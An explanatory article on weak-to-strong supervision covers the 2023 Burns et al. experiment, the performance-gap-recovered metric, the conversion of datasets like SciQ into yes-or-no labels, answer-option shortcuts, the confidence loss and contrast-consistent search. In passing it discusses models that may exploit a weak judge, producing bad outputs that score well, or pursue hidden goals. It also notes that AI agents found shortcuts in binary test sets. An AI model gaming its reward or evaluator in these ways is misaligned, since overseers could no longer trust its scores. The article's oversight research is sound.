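# Fixed-label tasks and open-ended outputs in weak-to-strong supervision

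## What is weak-to-strong supervision, and what makes a task open-ended?

In weak-to-strong supervision, a less capable AI model (the weak supervisor) supplies the training signal for a more capable one (the strong student). Researchers use it as a small-scale stand-in for a problem they expect to face later, when people will have to supervise AI systems that outperform them. A team at OpenAI introduced the experiment in December 2023, and researchers were still using its design and measure of success in 2026.

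The problem comes from how developers train assistants such as ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several of a model's replies to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. This assumes that people can tell a good reply from a bad one. Jan Leike, who worked on the 2023 experiment, wrote in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) that people hired to read ChatGPT or Claude responses could still usually tell what was going on.

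Humans will not be able to check every kind of output reliably. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the weak-to-strong experiment, describes a hypothetical assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, or whether the code is safe to run. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) opens with the same worry, at a time when models were already producing vast quantities of code.

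This failure is hard to study directly, because measuring how far a system falls short requires knowing the right answers, and the failure occurs where nobody knows them. Burns and colleagues therefore studied an analogous setup, in which a small model takes the place of the human and a large model takes the place of the superhuman system. The researchers know the right answers in this setup, so they can measure how far the large model falls short.

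### The experiment

For a task with a dataset of known answers, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Split the training data in half. Train a small model on one half with the correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the weak supervisor answer the other half. Its answers, mistakes included, are the weak labels.
3. Train a large model on that other half using only the weak labels. This is the strong student. Training it directly on the labels, with no attempt to correct for their errors, goes by the name of naive finetuning.
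4. Train the same large model on correct answers instead. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the model can do when the supervision is good.
5. Score the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model on a test set that none of them trained on.

For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues kept questions that shared a passage or premise in the same half of the data, so that the supervisor would not label questions about text it had trained on. They also gave the strong model the supervisor's probabilities (such as "70% likely true"), because plain true-or-false labels would have lost information. Their models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, so in the widest pairings a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4.

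They summed up each run in one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has gained 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1.

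PGR sometimes falls outside that range. In the text-classification experiments of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), a supervisor with 1 billion parameters scored 68.17%, and the ceiling for its 8-billion-parameter student was 72.15%. One method that combined several weak supervisors left the student at 67.03%, about one point below the supervisor. Because the supervisor and the ceiling were less than four points apart, that gives a PGR of about −0.29. A PGR figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the gap. PGR can also exceed 1, because the ceiling is the score that one particular training method reached, and another method can pass it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), a student trained on a weaker model's recorded attempts at interactive tasks beat the ceiling model on one group of tasks.

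The formula also needs three scores, and computing each one requires an answer key or a substitute for it. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that there will be no correct answers to train a ceiling model on when humans cannot evaluate the task, but they used correct answers in their experiments for scientific purposes.

### Why a student might outscore its supervisor

A model trained on a weak supervisor's labels might learn to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. The hope that it will do better rests on elicitation, which means getting a model to use what it already knows from pretraining rather than teaching it something new. Burns and colleagues gave the example of a model that can write a complicated program, which should, intuitively, also be able to tell whether the program does what the user asked. The weak labels then only need to indicate which of the model's existing abilities the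 task calls for, and labels that are often wrong may still do that. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post on the thinking behind the paper, applies the idea to truth. It describes training a model on questions that people can answer, in the hope that the model will extend the concept of a true answer to questions that they cannot.

There is some evidence that strong models already have the knowledge that weak supervision is meant to elicit. Burns and colleagues tested models on seven language tasks, with five solved examples in the prompt and no further training. On many of the tasks, the largest models performed nearly as well as the same models finetuned on correct answers. But the tasks were popular public benchmarks, and the researchers acknowledged that the models may have seen much of the material in pretraining.

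One obstacle is that the student may simply imitate its supervisor. With unlimited training data, naive finetuning should produce a perfect copy of the supervisor and a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero. The student outperforms its supervisor only because training stops early and the supervisor's errors are harder to learn than the task itself. In the 2023 experiments, students outscored their supervisors in nearly every setting, though by far less when the task was to predict human preferences between chatbot replies. The argument for weak-to-strong generalization also covers only abilities the student already has, and its natural examples are abilities to recognise something, such as whether a statement is true or whether a program is faithful to a request. It leaves open whether a weak signal can also draw out the ability to produce a good long piece of work.

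Weak-to-strong methods are one of two broad responses to weak supervision. They accept a weak supervisor and try to make the student generalise well from its supervision. The other response, scalable oversight, tries to strengthen the supervisor, for example by having a second AI system point out flaws in the work. Ansh draws this contrast in a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. He thinks researchers should mix the two freely and test them against each other.

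### Five formats, from a label to work nobody could specify

The word "task" covers very different demands on the student. The formats below run from the most closed to the most open.

| Step | What the student produces | Example | How someone can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A binary or multiple-choice label | Is this proposed answer to a science question right? | Compare with the key |
| 2 | A short answer with one correct value | The best next move in a chess puzzle | Compare with the key |
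| 3 | A long output with a checkable answer | A program, a formal proof | Run the tests or the proof checker |
| 4 | Free text with no single right answer | A reply to a user's request for advice | Ask readers what they think of it |
| 5 | Work the supervisor could not specify | A judgment on whether a new AI system is safe, drawn from hundreds of experiments | No reliable way known |

In a fixed-label task, such as step 1, the possible answers are listed in advance. In an open-ended task, the model must compose the output itself, and many different outputs could be good. Writing a program is open-ended because many programs can pass the same tests, but programs are still easy to grade. From step 4 onward, no procedure can mark the output right or wrong, so a person has to judge it, and at step 5 that judgment is unreliable too.

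*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a similar distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks cause no problems. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to say how. The dangerous ones, which Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, are those on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium for light waves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, so a poll of the leading experts would have given the wrong answer.

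Fuzziness and answer format are separate properties, though. "Did the agent harm a person at any point in this long record of its actions?" is a yes-or-no question, but it can be very hard to answer. A formal proof may run to thousands of lines, and a computer can still check it. The five steps simplify by combining both properties into one scale, because they often occur together. So when a method works at step 1 and fails at step 4, the cause could be the length of the output, the number of acceptable outputs or the quality of the checking.

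A single research project can also include both crisp and fuzzy work. Raising PGR on a given dataset is crisp. Coming up with the weak-to-strong experiment and deciding that PGR was worth measuring is fuzzy, because nobody could have written an answer key for it. Bowkis and colleagues give this as one example of what AI research agents might do at a later stage of automation, when agents handle much of the fuzzy work.

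At step 5, the supervisor lacks a usable specification for the task. At step 4, by contrast, a person who cannot write a good sonnet can still ask for one and has some idea whether they like the result. A comment under Ajeya Cotra's 2021 essay *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* describes someone at step 5, who wants a design for a fusion power generator but does not understand the subject well enough "to even ask the right questions". That person therefore has no standard for judging the design.

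Where a task falls in the table also depends on the supervisor. A domain expert may easily judge work that a layperson cannot. Bowkis and colleagues expect alignment research to become harder to supervise over time, because more capable agents will design more elaborate experiments. A task's place at the bottom of the table doesn't prove that the work is inherently difficult. Ansh suggests that designing secure cryptographic protocols may be just as hard as research on making advanced AI safe, and that people judge cryptography better mainly because they have put more work into it.

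### Labels, demonstrations and judgments

A supervisor can teach a student in three ways. It can give a label, chosen from a list of answers, for the student to match. It can write a demonstration, a whole output for the student to imitate. Or it can give a judgment of an output that it didn't write.

The difference between a label and a demonstration hardly matters for short answers such as a chess move, which is both. It matters much more for long outputs, because a supervisor can demonstrate only what it can produce but may be able to judge more than that. Leike ranks ways of training an AI system to do alignment research by the capability they give. Human demonstrations give the lowest level, and human evaluation of the system's own work gives a higher one because, he claims, evaluating is easier than generating. That claim is weakest for work at step 5, where by definition the evaluator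 cannot judge it either.

Judgments put open-ended work into a fixed-label format. The question "Which of these two replies is better?" has two possible answers, even if each reply is an essay. Leike treats the whole oversight problem as binary classification without access to the correct labels, with examples such as which response is less offensive or whether a statement is true. If he is right, experiments on yes-or-no tasks are much closer to the real problem than their quiz-like datasets make them seem.

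That defence covers only the first half of RLHF, which is building an accurate judge. Developers still have to train the writer against the judge's scores, and the writer may learn to produce bad outputs that score well. Burns and colleagues measured how accurately the student predicted human preferences, but they did not study the reinforcement learning step. They left for future work the question of whether a weakly supervised reward model would hold up during that step.

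Descriptions of weak-to-strong work do not always distinguish the three. Anthropic describes the weak teacher in its 2026 study as demonstrating "what it considers ideal outputs" to the strong model. But the full write-up, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that every testbed was a binary classification task, so the teacher supplied labels.

### What the 2023 experiment left out

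Burns and colleagues listed the ways their setup differs from the case it models and considered two of them the main ones.

One difference between current weak-to-strong experiments and the future problem they model is imitation saliency, or how easily the strong model can copy its supervisor's errors. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, and so at copying human errors, because they will be trained on huge amounts of human writing. Today's large models had no comparable training in copying small models. To test how much this matters, researchers added the weak supervisor's label to the text of every question, which made it trivial to copy. Under naive finetuning, the average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. The ordinary setup may therefore overstate how well the method works.

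The other concern is pretraining leakage. Simple science questions like those in the SciQ dataset almost certainly appeared in some form in the text that GPT-4 models learned from, whereas no one will have written down superhuman answers for future models to learn from. The researchers tested this in computer vision by using AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise models that had learned from images without category labels. These models still performed much better than AlexNet. That is reassuring about leakage, but sorting images into categories is also a choice from a fixed list.

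An appendix lists further assumptions behind the wider plan, including that pretrained models do not already pursue hidden goals. It also assumes that the first models able to automate alignment research will be only moderately superhuman, perhaps four orders of magnitude of effective compute beyond their supervisors.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" uses 22 language datasets, all converted to yes-or-no questions, and a preference task that asks which of two replies is better. Chess is the only main setting in which the student generates its answer, and that answer is a single move. The paper lists the answer format among the simplifications to relax in future work, "by generalizing our methods and results to complicated generative tasks".

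Later researchers have often used the same kind of task. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) includes tests on SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA, all from the 2023 list. Wen and colleagues did so for a practical reason. Their AI agents needed an outcome-gradable research problem, in which one objective score shows whether an idea worked, and PGR on labelled data provides that score. Their three testbeds cover chat preferences, mathematics and coding, but in the mathematics and coding sets the student only marks finished solutions as right or wrong and does not write its own.

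## How are open questions turned into fixed labels, and what does that remove?

Many of the 22 language datasets in the 2023 experiment began as multiple-choice tests, including SciQ, a set of school science questions. Burns and colleagues describe in an appendix how they turned these tests into yes-or-no questions.

Welbl, Liu and Gardner (2017), in *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions*, describe how they built SciQ. A crowd worker chose one of three textbook paragraphs and wrote a question about it, with an answer of at most three words. Another worker then added three wrong answers, or distractors, with suggestions from a model trained on distractors from real exams. The team collected 13,679 questions this way for $10,415. One question is "What is the least dangerous radioactive decay?", with the options alpha, beta, gamma and zeta decay. The correct answer is alpha decay.

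### One question through the conversion

1. **Split the question into pairs.** A question Q with k candidate answers becomes k separate items of the form (Q, Aᵢ). An item gets the label 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The decay question yields four items, and only the one with "alpha decay" gets a 1.
2. **Balance the labels.** The researchers keep as many wrong answers as right ones for each question. The alpha item therefore stays along with one wrong item, say beta decay. If one label still makes up more than 55% of a dataset, they drop items with that label at random until the two are equal.
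3. **Replace the model's output layer.** A language model normally ends in a layer that scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and it writes by choosing one token after another. The researchers swap this for a layer with just two outputs, which starts from the weights for the tokens "0" and "1". The model can no longer write anything. It reads an item and returns the probability that the answer is correct.
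4. **Collect the weak labels.** The weak supervisor, trained on other questions in the same format, reads both items. Suppose it gives alpha decay 0.7 and beta decay 0.6. Those two numbers become the student's training targets. They do not have to add up to 1, because the supervisor reads each item separately and may accept both answers.
5. **Score the student.** The test set contains equal numbers of both labels, so random guessing scores 50%. A student that accepts alpha decay and rejects beta decay gets two items out of two.

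Welbl and colleagues had told their workers not to write yes-or-no questions. After the conversion, every SciQ question is one.

In ANLI, a statement may follow from a passage, contradict it, or do neither, and the researchers merged the last two categories. Each item in the chat-preference data pairs two whole replies, so the model gives each reply a single score and turns the difference between the scores into a probability.

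### What each step removes

Neither the student nor the supervisor has to come up with "alpha decay", because a crowd worker already took it from a textbook. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, formally state the difference between producing an answer and choosing one. Let A_Q be the set of all correct answers to a question Q. To produce an answer, a model gets only Q and must return something in A_Q. In a multiple-choice test, it also gets one correct answer and several wrong ones, and only has to separate the correct answer from the rest.

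The 2023 format sits between these two. The student sees one candidate at a time and must decide whether it belongs to A_Q, without comparing it with the alternatives. Chandak and colleagues call this verification and argue that it is strictly harder than picking from a list. Whether it is also easier than producing an answer depends on the task. Either way, a student that verifies a candidate cannot propose a better answer than the ones it is given, and its judgments do not show whether it could have produced the right answer itself.

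The short answers also remove ambiguity and partial credit. Skin stops alpha particles, but an alpha source that someone swallows or inhales can do more damage than a beta or gamma source. A good written answer to the decay question would mention this, and a teacher might give half marks for a muddled version, but the label can only be 1 or 0. The preference data keeps the length and ambiguity of the replies, but its label records only which reply was preferred, not whether either was good.

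Many multiple-choice questions also depend on their options to make sense. When Chandak and colleagues removed the options from two hard benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, they had to discard more than half of the questions because they were too vague or had several correct answers. The remaining questions were skewed towards science and mathematics. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) rewrote medical exam questions in open form for *ReMedQA*, but left out the PubMedQA dataset because its yes-or-no format did not allow this.

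Balancing the labels gives researchers information that a real supervisor would lack. They know before training that half of the items are correct and that a supervisor with no knowledge would score 50%. Someone reviewing a model's code changes doesn't know what share of them are sound. Some methods for correcting a supervisor's mistakes depend on knowing the share of correct items.

### The same questions with and without options

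*It is Too Many Options* (2025) introduced *FreeMedQA*, a benchmark that pairs multiple-choice medical exam questions with free-response versions. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B scored on average 39.43 percentage points lower when they had to write the answer. People's scores also fell without options, but by only 22.29 points, so the format being harder for anyone explains only part of the models' drop.

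Cocchieri and colleagues gave 11 models each question in seven versions: the original multiple-choice question, five variations on its options and an open question. Large models generally did better with options, but small models often did better without them, which suggests that plausible wrong answers misled the small models. A language model matched each free answer to one of the original options, and it agreed with human annotators on 95.5% of 300 sampled matches.

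If answer options hold back small models and help large ones, a multiple-choice test in a weak-to-strong experiment will exaggerate the gap between supervisor and ceiling, which is the denominator of PGR. But the 2023 supervisors were trained on the format, unlike the models in *ReMedQA*, and that training may have removed some of the small models' disadvantage.

Overall scores also hide how much a model's answers change with the question format. GPT-5-mini averaged 84.4% across the seven versions of each question in *ReMedQA*, but got all seven right for only 58.0% of the questions. Across the models, accuracy fell most when the researchers replaced the correct option with "None of the provided options".

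Chandak and colleagues found a similar drop outside medicine. On the GPQA-Diamond questions that still made sense without options, accuracy fell by over 20% across models, and the best model they tested scored 60%. Some models also changed rank.

Their test on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, comes closest to the 2023 format. In one version, Qwen2.5-7B judged each candidate answer separately, and a question counted as correct only if the model judged every candidate correctly. The model scored about 50% this way and about 52% when it wrote its own answers, but it often succeeded on different questions. Agreement between the two sets of results, measured by Scott's π, was only 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Ordinary multiple choice agreed even less with the written-answer results, at 0.26, mostly because the model picked the right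 option for problems it could not solve on its own.

A student's average on yes-or-no items may therefore be close to its average on written answers but give little information about which questions it can answer unaided. PGR has the same limitation because it is calculated from three such averages.

### Scoring well without reading the question

Part of the benefit models get from answer options doesn't depend on seeing the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models the answer options from three datasets without the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models beat the baseline of always choosing the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points. The researchers found no evidence that memorised test questions alone explained this. Models could sometimes infer the question from the options, but that did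 not account for the whole effect.

Chandak and colleagues went further and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to find the right answer from the options alone.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without the question | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (misconceptions) | 83% | 50% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a scene continues) | 87% | 25% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 41% | 10% |

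The trained model, which saw only the answer options, did slightly better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of four, which should make guessing harder. A language model wrote the extra options. The trained model also scored 93% on GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of HellaSwag meant to fix such problems. These scores show how much information the options give away, but, as Chandak and colleagues acknowledge, they do not prove that a model uses that information when it also sees the question.

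Newer models can still beat chance on multiple-choice questions when they see only the answer options. Cocchieri and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B only the options from medical exams, and the models typically scored between 40% and 50%, where guessing would give 25%. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, includes a similar test in which a model answers from the options and guesses the missing question, and a second model judges whether the guess was close enough to the original to help.

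HellaSwag is one of the 22 datasets in the 2023 experiment. If the supervisor learned to recognise what correct endings look like and the student learned to do this better, PGR would rise without either model understanding the scene any better. The conversion removes one way this could happen, because a student that sees a single ending cannot look for the odd one out among four. Balepur and colleagues found signs that models rely partly on such comparisons.

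Other clues survive, though. Zeta decay doesn't exist, so a student could reject that item without knowing anything about radiation. In research on textual inference, the kind of task found in ANLI, models could often judge whether a statement followed from a passage by reading only the statement. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) compares this with answering from options alone. The inference research is the closer precedent for a converted SciQ item, because both tasks have only one candidate statement. The AI agents in Wen and colleagues' study also found shortcuts in binary test sets.

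### Why researchers use the format anyway

Researchers turn open questions into fixed labels mainly because they can score the labels exactly. The gap between supervisor and ceiling may be only a few points, so a grader's mistakes could easily obscure it. When Burns and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023, there was no good automatic way to grade free text. Chandak and colleagues argue that language models became reliable enough to do this only recently, and only when they have a correct answer to compare with. On MATH, DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the true grading was 0.72 when it judged answers unaided and 0.98 when it had the reference answer. On the two other benchmarks, human graders spent over a minute on each response.

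Yes-or-no items also make experiments easier to run. Burns and colleagues say their setup gives quick results because it needs no human participants and works with any pair of models. This let them test many combinations of supervisor and student on all 22 datasets. It also let EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeat the experiment with models of 0.5 and 8 billion parameters on 25 datasets and try several training methods.

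Cost is a weaker reason to use multiple choice in benchmarks that let models reason before they answer. Chandak and colleagues found that grading free responses cost no more overall than a multiple-choice test, partly because models wrote more when they had options to consider. However, a student with a two-way output layer writes nothing, so fixed labels do make it cheaper to train.

A fixed label also provides the answer key that the strong ceiling depends on. With balanced labels, accuracy runs from 50% to 100% on every dataset, so it makes sense to take the median across datasets, as Burns and colleagues did. With essays, someone would first have to write good ones and then decide how good the best possible essay could be. But a known ceiling doesn't help if every model reaches it, as happened on four of EleutherAI's datasets, where the supervisor, student and ceiling models all scored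 above 0.999 out of 1 and left no gap to recover.

The format also suits one purpose of the original work. Burns and colleagues hoped that weak supervision could eventually produce better reward models and safety classifiers, which only have to recognise good answers.

Researchers could now move partly away from fixed labels while keeping exact answers by having the student write a short answer and a language model check it against the reference, as Chandak and colleagues do in their evaluations. SciQ has a version that asks for the answer directly, although the model finds it in a passage supplied with the question. This approach works only when a question has one correct answer or a short list of them. Chandak and colleagues have not tested whether models could fool the checker by giving vague answers or several at once, which matters more once a student trains against it. They also exclude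 translation, summarisation, theorem proving and coding, where comparing an output with a single reference does not work. For these they suggest running the code or having a language model grade the output against a list of criteria.

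## Why does a small set of possible answers help a student correct its supervisor?

A supervisor that can only answer "correct" or "incorrect" gives the same two answers thousands of times. When a student learns from those labels, the correct labels on similar items can outweigh an occasional wrong one. A small set of answers also lets researchers build further corrections into the training, using the student's own confidence or the fact that yes and no can't both be right.

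### Averaging labels on similar items

Suppose a supervisor labels 11 differently worded versions of one claim about alpha decay and gets each label right with probability 0.6. Suppose also that its errors are independent, so that a mistake on one version makes a mistake on the next no more likely. The chance that at least six of the 11 labels are right is

Σ (k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.75

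where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k labels out of 11. So a majority vote is right about 75% of the time, although each label is right only 60% of the time. With 101 labels the figure is about 98%.

The same arithmetic works against a supervisor that is usually wrong. If each label is right with probability 0.4, the majority of 11 labels is right only about 25% of the time, and more labels lower that further. With two options, all the wrong labels give the same answer, so averaging strengthens whichever answer the supervisor gives more often.

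Finetuning has an effect similar to taking a majority vote over the supervisor's labels. The student has to fit all the labels with one set of weights, so if it represents the 11 wordings almost identically, it has to give them almost the same probability. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest when that shared probability equals the average of the labels. If the supervisor marked seven of the 11 wordings correct, the student settles near 7/11, or 0.64, and accepts all 11, including the four that the supervisor rejected. The student can do this because it learned in pretraining that the wordings mean the same thing, whereas a weaker model might treat them as unrelated claims.

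To test how much the type of error matters, Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the internal features that a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family produced while reading SciQ questions.

- **Random errors.** They flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as a weak supervisor's. The student scored well above the labels it learned from.
- **Errors the student could copy.** The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce every mistake. It hardly improved on its supervisor.
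- **A mixture.** They took a supervisor that used 300 features and added random flips to its labels. The student recovered roughly the score the supervisor had before the flips.

In the mixed case, averaging removed the noise that the researchers had added and left the supervisor's own mistakes in place.

Real supervisors mostly make mistakes that repeated labeling doesn't correct. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a weak model would get the same items wrong again, because its errors don't come from a random process. If a supervisor rejects every claim that contains the word "radioactive", it rejects all 11 versions of such a claim, and the 11 labels hold no more information than one.

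Uneven accuracy also limits correction, even when errors are independent. Suppose a supervisor is 80% accurate on the easy half of the topics and 40% accurate on the hard half, so 60% overall. A majority of 11 labels is right about 99% of the time on the easy topics and 25% of the time on the hard ones, where people would most want the student to do better. The average is 62%, barely better than the supervisor.

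Students in the 2023 experiments showed signs of both averaging and copying. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, as it began to learn the supervisor's errors. This happened much faster when the researchers made the labels wrong on the longest questions, an easy pattern to learn. When they flipped labels at random, accuracy often kept rising throughout. Larger students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that one pretrained model's errors may be hard for another to fit with limited data.

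### Letting the student overrule a label

The student's own opinion can serve as an extra vote. Burns and colleagues did this with an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own predictions even when they disagree with the weak labels:

L(f) = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂ₜ(x))

- x is an item, such as a question with one proposed answer.
- f(x) is the student's probability that the answer is correct.
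- f_w(x) is the supervisor's probability, which is the weak label.
- f̂ₜ(x) is the student's own prediction rounded to a firm yes or no. It is 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise.
- CE is the cross-entropy between the student's probability and a target.
- α sets how much the student's own opinion counts. It starts at 0 and rises over the first 20% of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

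The formula is equivalent to training the student on a single blended target, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂ₜ(x).

In the earlier example, the supervisor wrongly gave beta decay a probability of 0.6 of being the least dangerous kind. Suppose the student gives it 0.2 and the threshold is 0.45. The student's prediction rounds to 0, and with α at 0.75 the target becomes 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.15. Naive finetuning would have pulled the student up towards 0.6, its supervisor's mistake, while the confidence loss moves it slightly down towards 0.15.

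The formula doesn't check whether the student is right. If the student had given 0.2 to alpha decay, the correct answer, the supervisor's 0.7 would have turned into a target of 0.175. Once α reaches 0.5, no weak label can put the target on the opposite side of one half from the student's rounded prediction. The supervisor influences the student mostly early in training, while α is still small, and through what the student learns from other items. The method therefore works only if the student's predictions are more accurate than the supervisor's labels where the two disagree. This fits Burns and colleagues' results on their yes-or-no tasks, where the loss helped most when the student was far larger than its supervisor and did slightly worse than naive finetuning for smaller students.

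Setting the threshold t requires knowing the mix of answers. The researchers reset t for every batch, the group of items the student processes together, so that half the items fall above it. Their batches held 32 items, so the 16 with the highest probabilities got a 1 and the rest got a 0. Without such a rule, the student could satisfy the second term of the loss by calling every answer correct.

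Half is the right share only because the researchers balanced the labels beforehand. Even then, a random batch of 32 contains exactly 16 correct answers only about 14% of the time, so a perfect student would get a few wrong targets in most batches. The rule produces many more wrong targets if the true share is far from half. If 29 of 32 proposed code changes were sound, it would mark at least 13 sound changes as faulty.

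Burns and colleagues say that in such cases one should estimate the share from the supervisor's predictions, which brings back the supervisor's errors. They also say the balancing is practical only when there are few classes. It made little difference for most pairs of models and datasets, but helped significantly in a few settings. Simpler confidence terms that only pushed the student's probability away from 0.5 gave poor results when the classes were very unequal or the researchers left out the balancing.

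Burns and colleagues also tried a version that needs no threshold. It multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the beta decay item, "correct" gets 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and "incorrect" gets 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the target for "correct" is 0.12 / 0.44, or about 0.27. In early tests, this version beat naive finetuning on two language tasks but did worse than the main confidence loss. They thought it might be adapted to tasks in which the model writes its answer, because it does not depend on the rest of the batch.

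That could work for single tokens, because a language model chooses each one from a fixed vocabulary and the product can be rescaled over that vocabulary. But two models can agree on nearly every next token and still disagree about whether the whole argument is sound. There is no obvious way to express confidence in a long text as one number, as there is for a verdict.

Another option is to train only on the labels in which the supervisor is most confident. Burns and colleagues tried this with the top 5% to 20% from each class. It helped when the weak labels were only about 60% accurate, but no longer helped when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

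### Checking that answers fit together

If a clear question has only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right, so a model's probabilities for the two should add up to 1. If a model gives both answers a probability of 0.7, at least one of those probabilities is wrong, even if nobody knows which answer is correct.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that uses this fact to find what a model knows without any labels.

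1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out with each answer. Call the version that ends in "Yes" x⁺ and the version that ends in "No" x⁻.
2. Run both through the model and record its activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. Otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the word at the end.
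4. Train a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations and returns a probability p that the statement is true. The probe minimises, over all the questions, [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. A probe could make that term zero by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the second term penalises it unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero. The total penalty is 0 + 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.01 + 0.09 for 0.8 and 0.3, and 0 + 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1. The second term would not work alone, because a probe could make it zero by assigning 0 to both statements. To answer a question after training, the method averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 give a 0.75 chance that the answer is yes.

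Burns, Ye and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets with balanced labels. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of the datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% when the researchers asked the models directly and balanced their answers. A similar classifier trained on correct labels averaged 83.7%. When the prompt began with wrongly answered examples, UnifiedQA's accuracy on direct questions fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed accurate on that model.

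The CCS loss stays the same if the probe swaps its "true" and "false" labels, so CCS sorts statements into two groups without showing which group is true. The researchers scored whichever naming gave the higher accuracy, and described in an appendix a way to choose the naming without labels. In principle, a weak supervisor only slightly better than chance could also make this choice, given enough labels, because there are only two options. With five groups, it would have to choose among 120 ways to assign the names.

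A bigger problem is that other properties besides truth also flip between a statement and its negation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) shows that arbitrary features can satisfy the structure that CCS relies on. The supervisor's opinion is a worrying example. A supervisor who agrees with "Yes" disagrees with "No", so a probe that predicts the supervisor's opinion could be perfectly consistent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that step 3 removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the word at the end, and that the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge. Consistency therefore rules out some of the student's possible wrong answers, but not those that are consistent with each other.

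CCS needs a statement and its negation because its penalty compares the two. An essay has no negation, and two essays on the same subject can both be good or both be bad, so their chances of being good need not add up to 1. CCS could instead contrast the answers "yes" and "no" to the question "Is this essay good?" But Burns, Ye and colleagues require questions with well-defined answers, and this question may not have one, because an essay can be good in some ways and poor in others.

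A related check for comparisons is whether the verdict stays the same when the two outputs swap places. Suppose a judge reads two replies together and favours whichever comes first. It gives reply A a 0.65 chance of being better when A comes first and 0.45 when A comes second. Averaging the two gives 0.55 and cancels the preference for first place. The 2023 preference experiments had this consistency built in, because the model scored each reply separately, so swapping them always turned a probability p into 1 − p. But swapping cannot reveal a preference for longer replies, because the judge will choose the longer one in either order.

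Training a student to answer consistently does not always improve it. Burns and colleagues also had their strong students rephrase each item and penalized them when the answer changed, but found no improvement on the datasets they tried.

### What researchers have proved

Lang and colleagues formalize the averaging explanation. In their setting, the supervisor either gives an item a label from a finite set {1, …, k} or leaves it unlabelled. Each item has neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same film review. They call a student robust at an item if it gives the item and its neighbours the same label.

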